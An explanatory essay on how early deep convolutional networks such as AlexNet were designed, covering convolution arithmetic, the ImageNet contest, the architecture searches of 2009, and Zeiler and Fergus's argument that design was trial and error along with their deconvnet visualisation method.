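# Trial and error in the design of early deep convolutional networks, and the case for understanding why architectures work

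## Convolutional networks and the choices their designers face

A convolutional network is a neural network used mainly to recognise what images contain. Like other neural networks, it is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. The image passes through a stack of layers, most of which slide small grids of these numbers over the previous layer's output. Before the numbers get their final values, a designer chooses the network's architecture, which consists of the number of layers, the size of the grids and the connections between layers. Researchers have built such networks since about 1990, at first to read handwritten digits. In 2012 one of them, AlexNet, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but nobody could explain why its architecture worked so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) argued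 that without such an explanation, designers can improve their networks only by trial and error. Judging that claim requires knowing what designers choose between and what would count as an explanation.

### One image through the network

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. The first convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights. A filter starts in the top left corner of the image. The program multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map, and each filter produces its own.

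Here is the calculation for a 4×4 image in one colour, where 0 is black and 9 is white, with a 2×2 filter that moves one pixel at a time:

```
image          filter     feature map      after ReLU     after pooling

0  0  9  9     -1  1       0   18    0      0  18   0      18  18
0  0  9  9     -1  1       9    9   -9      9   9   0      18   9
0  9  9  0                18    0  -18     18   0   0
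0  9  9  0
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers four zeros, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, it covers a 0 and a 9 in each row, and the sum is (−1×0) + (1×9) + (−1×0) + (1×9) = 18. In the bottom right corner, the white pixels are on the left, and the sum is −18. The filter subtracts the pixel values on its left from those on its right, so it gives a large positive number where dark turns to light from left to right, a large negative number where light turns to dark, and zero where the two sides match.

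Next comes the ReLU, the function max(0, x), which replaces every negative response with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A convolution only multiplies and adds, so without the ReLU, any number of convolutional layers in a row could compute nothing more than a single layer could.

Max pooling then slides a window over the map (2×2 here, again one step at a time) and keeps only the largest response in each window. This shrinks the map and makes the exact position of an edge matter less. Some networks also even out the strength of responses across feature maps.

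The second convolutional layer takes the feature maps of the first as its input. Each filter has a set of weights for each map it reads, and adds the results together. Since each response in the first layer summarises a patch of pixels, a response in the second depends on a larger patch, and the patch grows with each further layer.

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes two distinguishing properties of a convolutional layer: each response depends only on a local patch of the input, and the same filter is applied at every location. Together, these properties greatly reduce the number of weights. A layer of 96 filters, each 11×11 pixels and three colours deep, has 96 × 363 = 34,848 weights. For an image 227 pixels square, the same layer would need about 45 billion weights if it had a separate one between every input number and every response.

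The last few layers do have a separate weight for every such pair, so they are called fully connected. The first of them takes all the remaining responses as one long list, and the last outputs one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "bus" become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

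How large a feature map comes out of a layer depends on the size of the input, the size of the filter, the stride (the number of positions the filter moves at each step) and the padding (a border of zeros that a designer may add around the input). Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, derive the relation by counting the places where the filter can sit:

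output = floor((input + 2 × padding − filter) / stride) + 1

The final 1 in the formula is for the filter's starting position at the left edge. From there, the filter can move (input + 2 × padding − filter) pixels, and dividing this distance by the stride gives the number of steps that fit. "Floor" means rounding down, because the filter doesn't take a last step that would carry it over the edge. For the small example, the formula gives (4 − 2)/1 + 1 = 3, which matches the 3×3 map above.

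AlexNet's first layer uses an 11×11 filter with a stride of 4. On an image 227 pixels wide, without padding, the filter has (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across and as many down. (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton that describes the network, gives the width as 224 pixels, which would allow 54 positions with one column of pixels left over.) With a stride of 2, the same filter would have 109 positions across, and the layer would produce a more detailed map but take nearly four times as much computation.

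### What training sets and what a person sets

The weights in the filters start at arbitrary values and training adjusts them, so nobody has to write the filters by hand. The program runs a labelled image through the network and measures the error, called the loss, usually as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a bus. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, and the program moves all the weights a small step in the right direction. It then takes the next batch of images. This process set all 60 million weights in AlexNet.

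A person chooses the architecture, which includes how many layers there are, how large each filter is, how far it moves at each step (its stride), how many filters a layer has, where pooling happens, and which feature maps feed which filters. Ordinary training cannot make these decisions because it works by small adjustments. Changing a weight from 0.30 to 0.31 changes the loss slightly, which indicates whether to raise or lower the weight, but a stride must be a whole number and so cannot be adjusted this way. A larger filter also adds untrained weights, so to find out whether it helps, the designer has to train the altered network, usually from the beginning.

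That is hard because there are so many options. Suppose a designer uses five convolutional layers and allows, for each, three filter sizes, two strides, three numbers of filters, and pooling or no pooling. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 versions of each layer and 36⁵, or about 60 million, networks. Some of these are impossible under the output-size formula. A stride of 2 halves the map, as does pooling if its window moves two positions at a time, and a 227-pixel image is too small to be halved ten times. But more than four in five of the designs halve the map six times or fewer, and with suitable padding those all work. The count also leaves out the depth of the network, the size of the fully connected layers, the pattern of connections and the training settings.

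Krizhevsky and colleagues needed five to six days to train AlexNet once on two graphics processors, which were built for video games and do many multiplications at the same time. The arithmetic behind that figure appears in Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. The network performs about a billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image, and the backward pass that adjusts the weights takes twice as many. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the set, the total is about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. An ordinary processor of the time would have taken well over a month. Zeiler and Fergus, with a single graphics processor, reported about 12 days for their own network. At five days each, training the 60 million designs would take one pair of graphics processors about 828,000 years, and a thousand pairs 828 years. Designers in 2012 could try dozens of architectures,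 perhaps hundreds, so they had to find some way to choose which ones.

### The ImageNet contest

To compare designs, researchers need the same images and the same measure of success. From 2010 the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge supplied both. ImageNet itself is a collection of more than 14 million photographs from the web, which online workers were paid to check against 21,841 categories. The contest used 1,000 of these categories, which from 2012 included 120 breeds of dog. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), reports that the 2012 edition had 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test.

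Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. A program that answers "apple" for a picture labelled "strawberry" has made no real mistake if the picture also contains an apple. The organisers therefore let each program name five classes and counted the answer as correct if the label was among them. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses is correct. The top-1 error counts only the first guess. When Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt AlexNet as a single network, it had a top-1 error of 40.5% and a top-5 error of 18.1% on the same images. Five random guesses would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. Russakovsky and colleagues found that both measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 they used only the top-5 error.

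By that measure, the winners of 2010 and 2011 had errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet's error was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images, while the runner-up's was 26.2%. The runner-up and the two earlier winners all relied on hand-designed image features. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives later figures, which fall to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. After that, the classification contest had little room left to show improvement.

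The organisers kept the test labels secret, so contestants compared their own designs on the validation set, whose images are not used to adjust the weights. Performance on the training images is a poor guide, because a large network can fit them closely without getting any better at new ones. When Zeiler and Fergus enlarged several layers of their network, its top-1 error fell from 33.1% to 10.0% on the training images, but only from 38.4% to 38.3% on the validation images. Anyone who compares hundreds of designs on the same 50,000 validation images will end up choosing a design partly because it happened to do well on those images, and the hidden test set guards against that.

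### Knowing that a design works and knowing why

Once a network scores well, its designers can ask which parts are responsible. The usual method is ablation, which means removing or altering one part and measuring the change in performance. Zeiler and Fergus did this with their copy of AlexNet and trained each reduced version from scratch. Removing two of the middle convolutional layers raised the top-5 error from 18.1% to 22.1%, and removing two of the fully connected layers raised it to 22.4%. Removing all four layers raised it to 50.1%, an increase of 32 percentage points, compared with about eight for the two separate increases combined.

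They took this as a sign that the network's overall depth matters, which is a fair reading, but it restates the measurements more than it explains them. An ablation shows that a part contributes in the particular network and on the particular images tested. It does not show what the missing layers had been computing, why either pair could partly make up for the loss of the other, or whether adding a ninth layer to AlexNet would help.

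Designing an architecture by trial and error means training candidates and choosing the one that scores best, without being able to predict which it will be. The candidates need not be random. Most designers start from a network that already works and follow hunches about what to change. A good hunch saves a lot of computing time, but the process is still trial and error if nobody can predict the best candidate from an understanding of what the network computes.

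Mechanistic understanding of a network means knowing what its parts compute and how they produce its output, well enough to predict the effect of a change. Anyone can understand the 2×2 filter above in this way. From its four weights, one can predict that it will give zero on a horizontal edge and that, with the signs swapped, it will pick out edges where light turns to dark. In 2012 nobody could make such predictions for AlexNet as a whole, although its makers could look up all 60 million of its weights.

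When choosing the stride of the first layer, a designer can use the output-size formula to calculate exactly how many positions a stride of 2 will give, and to estimate roughly how much computation it will need, but not to predict the error. The designer can train one network with each stride and keep the better one. To learn why it is better, the designer would have to find out what the coarser stride loses from the image and which later layers needed that information. Zeiler and Fergus hoped to find this out from pictures of what the filters respond to.

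A designer with an explanation of why an architecture works can go straight to a promising design instead of trying a list of candidates, but still has to train the new network, since the explanation may be wrong. The explanation may also apply when the problem changes. A designer who knows only that one stride beat another on 227-pixel photographs will probably have to repeat the comparison when the images are twice as wide.

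## How AlexNet's architecture was chosen, 2009 to 2012

Three years before AlexNet, two research groups looked for good architectures more systematically than most designers. One group varied the components of a network and compared the results, while the other generated thousands of networks at random and kept the best. Krizhevsky, who did most of the work on AlexNet, did not have time for a full comparison or a mass screening, because each of his networks took days to train.

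### Two systematic searches in 2009

Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, at New York University, compared network components in *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009). Their networks had one or two stages, each with a set of filters, a nonlinear function (in AlexNet, the ReLU) and a pooling step. They asked whether the choice of nonlinear function matters, whether learned filters beat random ones, and whether two stages beat one. One of their main tests was on Caltech-101, a small collection of photographs in 101 categories.

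The nonlinear function mattered most. Networks did best if they rectified the responses (for example, by dropping the minus signs) and then evened out the contrast between neighbouring responses. Networks with two stages also did better than networks with one. More surprisingly, a two-stage network with random, untrained filters classified almost 63% of the Caltech-101 test images correctly, compared with just over 65% for the best trained version. On a dataset that small, most of the accuracy came from the architecture, and training the filters added little.

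Many designers at the time first trained their filters on unlabelled images, a step called unsupervised pre-training. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, a follow-up from November 2011 posted in 2016, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues noted recent results in which this step added little once a network had the right nonlinear functions. Krizhevsky and colleagues left it out of AlexNet to simplify their experiments, although they expected it would have helped.

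Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009) carried out the mass screening in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation*. They wanted to model the brain's visual system and faced a problem that designers of convolutional networks share. When a model performs badly, nobody can tell whether the idea behind it is wrong or whether someone picked the wrong filter size. So they tried as many settings as possible. A program drew random settings for 7,500 three-layer networks, including the number of filters in each layer (from 16 to 256), the filter sizes, and the details of normalisation and pooling. The filters in each network then adapted to unlabelled video clips, which for a third of the networks came from the television series *Law & Order*.

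To screen the networks, Pinto and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each one to tell computer-generated cars from planes, using 150 training images of each. Scores ranged from 50%, which is chance, to above 80%. The five best networks from each group of 2,500 went on to four further tests, which included photographs of faces. They generally beat five leading published vision systems, and the best network came first on every test. Luck in the screening can't explain these results, because the further tests used new images and mostly new kinds of object.

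About one network in 500 was good. Someone who tried 20 random designs from this family would have had a 4% chance of finding a good one, and would have needed to try about 350 for a 50% chance. Pinto and colleagues wrote that such networks would be hard to find by "manual" trial and error. Their screening took about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles, or roughly half an hour per network on one console.

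They didn't find out why the best networks did better than the rest. When they plotted the scores against individual settings, all five of the best networks had the same value for one setting and widely spread values for others, which they offered only as a hint. They called understanding how the networks worked "another, larger task". So the method was still trial and error, but on a scale that no person could manage by hand, and with a proper check on the result.

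### AlexNet layer by layer

AlexNet has eight layers with weights. The table gives their sizes, with the number of weights worked out from the filter dimensions.

| Layer | Filters or units | Size of each filter | Feature map | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 | 11×11×3, stride 4 | 55×55 | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 | 5×5×48 | 27×27 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 | 3×3×256 | 13×13 | 885,000 |
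| 4, convolutional | 384 | 3×3×192 | 13×13 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 | 3×3×192 | 13×13 | 442,000 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | | | 37.7 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | | | 16.8 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | | | 4.1 million |

Max pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5 roughly halves the width of the feature map each time. Layers 1 and 2 have a normalisation step before the pooling.

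AlexNet's five convolutional layers together hold less than 4% of its weights, and the fully connected layers hold the rest. Yet Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one convolutional layer made the network worse. Removing a middle layer raised top-1 error by about 2 percentage points. They took this as evidence that depth matters.

Anyone rebuilding the network has to infer some of its settings. Krizhevsky and colleagues never mention a border of zeros around the input to layer 2, but a 5×5 filter fits in only 23 positions across a map 27 wide, so the layer must have two zeros on each side to produce a map of the same width. In their workshop slides of October 2012, they gave the number of responses in layer 1 as 253,440, which equals 55 × 48 × 96 and doesn't correspond to a square map. The 2017 reprint of the paper has 290,400, or 55 × 55 × 96.

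### Choices that came from images and from hardware

Krizhevsky and colleagues chose a convolutional network because, they argued, even ImageNet is too small to specify the problem of recognising objects, so the network needs some prior knowledge built in. A convolutional network assumes that pixels depend mainly on others nearby (locality), which justifies its small filters, and that the same kinds of pattern appear all over an image (stationarity), which justifies reusing those filters at every position. They called these assumptions "mostly correct". They expected a convolutional network to be much easier to train than an ordinary network with layers of similar size, and its best possible accuracy to be only slightly lower.

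A designer could have used this explanation to predict, before training, that a convolutional network would do better with limited data. But it applies to every convolutional network, so it could not have helped the designer choose between two of them.

Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the ReLU to shorten training. The usual function at the time was tanh, which they described in their slides as "very bad (slow to train)". Its output flattens out as the input grows. At an input of 3, its slope is about 0.01, so a change in the weights hardly affects the output, and the training procedure gets little indication of which way to move them. The ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh, with the best learning rate chosen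 for each. If the factor had been the same for AlexNet, a single training run with tanh would have taken about a month.

Jarrett and colleagues had also found that rectification helps, but Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that the effect was different, because the main difficulty on Caltech-101 is overfitting (fitting the training images without getting better at new ones), whereas the ReLU helped AlexNet fit its training images faster. Researchers could therefore choose a component based on results from one dataset and find that it helps on another for a different reason.

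Krizhevsky split AlexNet across two graphics processors (GPUs) because the network did not fit in the 3 GB of memory on one. He put half of the filters on each GPU and let the two exchange results only at certain layers. The filters in layer 3 take input from all the maps of layer 2, but those in layers 2, 4 and 5 take input only from the maps on their own GPU. Each filter in layer 2 is therefore 48 maps deep, although layer 1 produces 96 maps.

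Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that choosing which layers to connect is "a problem for cross-validation", which means trying several patterns and comparing them on images kept out of training. They reported no such comparison. The advantage they mentioned was being able to adjust the amount of communication until it took an acceptable share of the computing time.

The split also made the first-layer filters specialise, which its designers had not planned. In every run, the filters on one processor came to respond to shapes largely regardless of colour, and those on the other came to respond mostly to colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed this to the restricted connections between the two processors.

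Krizhevsky and colleagues said that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to wait. Memory was probably the less restrictive limit by the end, since according to their slides, training used about 2 GB on each of two 3 GB GPUs. The total was too much for one card, but a third of the memory on each was free.

### What tuning and measurement settled

Response normalisation reduces a strong response if other filters also respond strongly at the same place. For filter i at a given position, the network replaces the response aᵢ with

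bᵢ = aᵢ / (k + α × Σ aⱼ²)^β

where the sum runs over n neighbouring feature maps, including map i itself. Krizhevsky and colleagues used k = 2, n = 5, α = 0.0001 and β = 0.75. With these values, a response of 100 becomes 44 if the four neighbouring maps are silent, but only 23 if they also stand at 100.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compared local response normalization to lateral inhibition, in which active nerve cells dampen their neighbours. The analogy is loose, because the feature maps are "neighbours" only in an arbitrary numbering. They chose the method's four constants with a validation set, gave no other reason for the values, and didn't list the ones they rejected.

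Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton gave no strong theoretical reason for using normalisation in AlexNet. A tanh network needs it to keep the inputs away from the flat parts of the curve, but as they pointed out, a ReLU has no flat part on the positive side. They kept normalisation because they found that it improved results on new images. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the test error of a four-layer network from 13% to 11%.

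In most earlier networks, pooling windows did not overlap. In AlexNet, each window is three positions wide and starts two positions after the last, so neighbouring windows share a row or column. Krizhevsky and colleagues observed that networks with overlapping windows were slightly harder to overfit, but did not explain why.

Their measured gains, in percentage points of error on the 2010 contest images, were these:

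| Change | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-processor network, compared with a smaller one on a single processor | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging predictions over ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |

In the last row, the trained network classifies five patches of the picture and their mirror images, and the program averages the ten answers. This doesn't change the architecture, but it improved accuracy about as much as response normalisation did.

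The figure for two processors doesn't measure the benefit of splitting the network alone. The smaller network it was compared with had half as many filters in its first four convolutional layers and no split, so the comparison changes both the number of filters and the pattern of connections. To separate the two effects, Krizhevsky would have needed an unsplit network with all the filters, but that network didn't fit on a single processor.

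Krizhevsky and colleagues explain in a footnote that they did not halve layer 5 or the fully connected layers in the single-processor network, because they wanted the two networks to have about the same number of weights. Based on the filter dimensions, the single-processor network has 59.8 million weights and AlexNet has 61.0 million. They concluded that the comparison favours the single-processor network, because it is more than "half the size" of AlexNet. They may be right, but because AlexNet also had more filters, nobody can tell from the 1.7-point difference whether the split itself helped, did nothing or did some harm that the extra filters made up for.

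"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" gives a single figure for each comparison, with no range over repeated runs from different starting weights. The 1.4-point gain from normalisation is probably real, especially as normalisation also helped on CIFAR-10, but the 0.4-point gain from overlapping pooling might be partly luck.

Even at face value, the three architectural gains account for less than half of AlexNet's lead in the 2012 contest. They add up to 2.7 points of top-5 error, if they can be added. A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%, 8 points better than the runner-up, and the winning entry did better still by averaging seven networks. The rest of the lead must have come from what the researchers did not measure in this way, such as the network's overall size and depth, the ReLUs that made training a network this large practical, and the methods used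 to reduce overfitting.

One of those methods was dropout, which sets each response in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half during training. They reasoned that a unit can't rely on particular other units if these keep disappearing, so it has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of units. Without dropout the network overfitted badly, though they gave no figure.

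### Numbers without a stated reason

Krizhevsky and colleagues reported the size of the first filters, the stride of 4 and the number of filters in every layer, but did not explain how they chose them. They also did not explain why they used 5×5 and 3×3 filters in later layers, put 4,096 units in layers 6 and 7, or followed only certain layers with pooling.

We can guess at some of the reasons. At a stride of 1, layer 1 alone would need about 1.6 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, compared with roughly a billion for the whole of AlexNet, so the amount of computation rules out that stride. It does not clearly rule out a stride of 2, which would raise layer 1 from about 0.1 to 0.4 billion steps, although the later layers would also need more computation unless the designer shrank the maps some other way. The amount of computation does not explain why the filters are 11 pixels wide, since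 narrower ones would have needed less.

The numbers of filters also seem to have been chosen partly for convenience. Each processor holds 48, 128, 192, 192 and 128 filters in the five convolutional layers. These are all multiples of 16, and graphics processors work most efficiently on batches of such sizes. But this doesn't explain why layer 3 has 384 filters in total and layer 1 has 96, or show whether the reverse would have been worse.

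Depth is a partial exception, since they tested networks with fewer convolutional layers. They also built networks with a sixth convolutional layer, which they first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. After further training on the contest images, one of these had a top-5 error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for the standard network. It had both an extra layer and more than ten times as many training images, so the result doesn't show whether the standard network should have had six convolutional layers.

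### A year of retraining

The published paper describes Krizhevsky's final network, and *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), an account by a historian at the Computer History Museum in California, describes how he developed it. Krizhevsky had already written a program, cuda-convnet, that trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a graphics processor. In 2011 Sutskever, a fellow student at the University of Toronto who believed that networks would improve with more data, persuaded him to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended the program to run on several processors and trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

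For the next year, according to Hsu, Krizhevsky "constantly tweaked the network's parameters and retrained it" until it beat its competitors. "Parameters" here means the settings that a person chooses, not the weights. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) also describes him continuously refining and retraining the network over the same period. Hinton, his supervisor, summed up Krizhevsky's part as "Alex made it work".

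At five to six days per run, the computer could complete about 66 runs of the final network in a year. Better code could have raised this to about 150 at most, because a run would still take 2.4 days at the processors' peak speed, which Dive into Deep Learning puts at about 1.6 trillion operations per second each. Krizhevsky could try more designs by stopping bad runs early or by testing ideas on smaller networks, as the team did with the ReLU and normalisation on CIFAR-10. Pinto and colleagues had screened 7,500 of their own networks, but screening that many full-size networks would have taken Krizhevsky 113 years.

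The abstract by Krizhevsky and colleagues on the conference's website probably describes an earlier version of the network than the final paper does. It gives 500,000 units and error rates of 39.7% (top-1) and 18.9% (top-5) on the 2010 images, compared with 650,000 units and rates of 37.5% and 17.0% in the final paper. If the abstract is older, later changes reduced top-1 error by 2.2 points, more than any single feature in the table above. It is unclear what those changes were. The abstract also lists two fully connected layers instead of three, but it may just leave out the output layer.

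In March 2025 the museum and Google, which had acquired the code along with the three researchers' company, released the source code of the 2012 version. The negotiations took five years, and part of the work was identifying the right version, because Hsu notes that there have been many. The final version preserves the settings Krizhevsky kept, which helps in checking details such as the padding, but the rejected settings are harder to recover. Neither Hsu nor the 2012 paper lists them or gives their number, so there is no published record of how many architectures Krizhevsky compared or how close the runners-up came.

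### How far the charge of trial and error holds

Zeiler and Fergus complained in 2013 that without an understanding of deep convolutional networks, improving them comes down to trial and error. Krizhevsky and colleagues answered a related complaint in the prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper. They recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues replied that careful design by people who understand the task does not scale, and that with enough data and computation "learning beats programming". They had already written in 2012 that their results would improve simply with faster processors and larger datasets.

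This argument is a convincing defence of learned filters, and the contest results support it, but it is less convincing for the architecture, which was not learned in training. Krizhevsky chose the stride by hand, as earlier researchers had designed their image features by hand, and he had less theory to guide him than they did.

Still, theory, hardware limits and earlier results narrowed the search. The argument about locality and stationarity favored convolutional networks, and the slope of the ReLU gave a reason to expect faster training, which a small experiment confirmed. Memory and training time limited the network's size. Krizhevsky also started from networks that already worked, including his own on CIFAR-10. In 2011, a convolutional network by Cireşan and others in Switzerland had won four smaller image-recognition contests.

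The small number of possible runs is evidence that Krizhevsky's choices were guided. If good designs had been as rare for him as they were for Pinto and colleagues, 66 random draws would have had only a 12% chance of including one. The comparison is rough because the networks and the standards for a "good" one were different. Still, either Krizhevsky's hunches were much better than chance or large networks trained on ImageNet work well across a range of dimensions, and one success isn't enough to tell which.

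Designers can have hunches and still work by trial and error, and many of AlexNet's design choices show no sign of anything more. Krizhevsky and colleagues added normalisation because it improved the score, although the argument for ReLUs suggested it was unnecessary, and they chose its constants using a validation set. They adopted overlapping pooling for a gain of less than half a point. A missing reason in a short conference paper does not prove that Krizhevsky had none, and he may well have had a good feel for filter sizes after years of training such networks. But that feel is hard to pass on, and anyone who wanted to improve on his design had to start guessing again. The evidence for trial and error is strongest at the first layer, where Krizhevsky and colleagues published neither a reason for the 11×11 filters and stride of 4 nor a comparison with any alternative.

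## Zeiler and Fergus's argument and their visualisation method, 2013

In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus, of New York University, used a new visualisation method to look for faults in their copy of AlexNet. Their remark about trial and error appears in the paper's introduction as a reason for wanting such a method. They revised the paper for a computer vision conference in 2014, and some of the changes affect how to judge the pictures.

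### The argument, and what would refute it

Zeiler and Fergus had a scientific complaint and a practical one. They found it "deeply unsatisfactory" as science that nobody could say how convolutional networks perform so well, and they objected that the work of building better ones was "reduced to trial-and-error". Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Convolutional networks recognise images very well.
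2. Nobody clearly understands how or why.
3. Without that understanding, people can find better networks only by trial and error.
4. Pictures of what the internal features respond to supply the understanding, or a useful part of it.

The scientific complaint depends only on the networks being good and unexplained, so it would stand even if trial and error were quick. The practical complaint also assumes that trial and error is a slow or unreliable way to find good designs, which Zeiler and Fergus did not argue for. Someone with enough processors to train thousands of full-size networks might keep finding better ones without understanding any of them. The remark about trial and error would then be true, but it would support only the scientific complaint.

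To test the claim that the networks work, Zeiler and Fergus checked whether the accuracy of their ImageNet network carried over to other collections of photographs. They kept its first seven layers fixed and trained only a new final layer. With 30 training images per class, it classified 86.5% of the Caltech-101 test images correctly, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method. On PASCAL, where one photograph can show several objects, it scored 79.0%, about three points below the leading contest entry. The claim holds, but only for networks trained on a great many images. When they trained the same architecture on Caltech-101 alone, it reached 46.5%, well below the 63% that Jarrett and colleagues had got from a small network with untrained filters.

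Refuting the claim of ignorance in 2013 would have required an account of AlexNet that predicted the effect of changing, say, its stride. Zeiler and Fergus listed three causes of the recent success: larger training sets, fast graphics processors, and better protection against overfitting, such as dropout. These causes explain why large networks in general had become practical, but not why one design would work better than another. The claim of ignorance is therefore fair for most of AlexNet's dimensions, though not for its small shared filters or its ReLUs, which its designers had justified.

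Designers would not need trial and error if they had another reliable way to improve networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues were counting on size, but a designer still has to know which parts to enlarge. When Zeiler and Fergus doubled the size of the two hidden fully connected layers in their copy of AlexNet, the top-5 error stayed at 18.1%. They gave no other evidence for the trial-and-error claim, such as a history of how earlier designers had worked. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) repeated the claim, citing only Zeiler and Fergus.

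Zeiler and Fergus wrote that understanding a network requires interpreting the activity in its intermediate layers. Even if that is true, their remedy for trial and error works only if interpretation also helps a designer. It would fail if people who had studied the pictures predicted the effects of changes to a network no better than people who had not.

### From one response back to pixels

Each filter in the first layer can be displayed as a small colour image. The filters in the second layer are harder to display. Their weights apply to dozens of feature maps instead of three colours, so a picture of them doesn't show which pattern of pixels would activate the filter.

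Researchers already had one way round this. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, had searched for the image that produces the strongest response in a chosen unit:

x* = argmax h(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's response to image x, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Fixing ‖x‖ at ρ stops the program from raising the response just by increasing the contrast. The program starts from random pixels, calculates how the response changes with each pixel, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the response. The weights stay fixed while the image changes, the reverse of training.

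Erhan and colleagues called this activation maximisation and, like Zeiler and Fergus four years later, hoped that such methods would help explain "how and why" deep networks work. They tried it on handwritten digits 28 pixels wide and on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. Most random starting points led to roughly the same image, which suggested that each unit responded most strongly to one pattern. This no longer held for patches 20 pixels wide, and AlexNet's images are more than ten times that width. Zeiler and Fergus objected that the method needs a carefully chosen starting point, and that a single best image shows nothing about the range of patterns a unit responds to.

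They began instead with real photographs that excite a unit strongly. A photograph alone isn't enough, because only part of it may have caused the response, as Erhan and colleagues had pointed out. So Zeiler and Fergus traced the response back through the network to the pixels. For this they adapted the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which Zeiler and others had proposed in 2011 as a way of learning features from unlabelled images. In the 2013 version the deconvnet learns nothing. It takes its weights from the trained network and works as follows:

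1. Run a photograph through the network. For each pooling window, record which position held the largest response. These records are the "switches".
2. Keep one response in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the position that its switch recorded, with zeros in the rest of the window.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: spread each value over the patch that it came from, in proportion to the weights of the filter that produced it.
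6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out the unpooling where a layer has no pooling, until the result is a grid of pixels.

The small network from the beginning of this report, with its 4×4 image and one 2×2 filter, is enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose we want to know what caused the 18 in the bottom left corner of its pooled map. That number came from a 2×2 window whose largest response was in the bottom left position, and the switch holds this position:

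```
window     switch         value going back    unpooled

 9   9     bottom left          18             0   0
18   0                                        18   0
```

The value is positive, so rectifying leaves it alone. The filter had produced it from the bottom left patch of the image, so the deconvnet puts a copy of the filter there, multiplied by 18:

```
filter      result                original image

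-1  1         0    0   0   0      0  0  9  9
-1  1         0    0   0   0      0  0  9  9
            -18   18   0   0      0  9  9  0
            -18   18   0   0      0  9  9  0
```

The result is an edge from dark to light in the bottom left corner, where the image also has one. The other white pixels have disappeared because they did not contribute to this response.

A program can get the same result by flipping the filter vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the unpooled map, which is how Zeiler and Fergus described the step. The flip is necessary because a filter placed above and to the left of a pixel multiplies that pixel by its bottom right weight. In a real layer, the deconvnet does this for every filter and adds up the results. It leaves out the normalisation steps.

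Without the switch, nobody could tell which of the four positions the 18 belongs in. A wrong guess would move the edge by a pixel in the small example, but in Zeiler and Fergus's network, neighbouring positions in the fifth layer are 16 pixels apart in the image. Each pooling layer on the way back to the image would also require more guesses.

The switches also determine much of what the picture looks like. The filters are the same for every photograph, and the rectifying step depends only on the values coming back. So if two photographs excite the same feature map, their pictures can differ in brightness and position, but any other difference must come from the switches or the border of the image. The variety among the pictures for one feature map therefore comes from the photographs. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point, saying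 that the deconvnet depends on an image and does not directly show learned features.

Springenberg and colleagues had a good way to test this because their network had no pooling layers and therefore no switches. Without any photograph, the deconvnet produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for higher ones. Their explanation was that a unit in a higher layer responds to many different patterns, so no single image can represent it. If they are right, a deconvnet picture of a unit in a high layer shows which parts of one photograph excited it, and we have to infer what the unit responds to in general.

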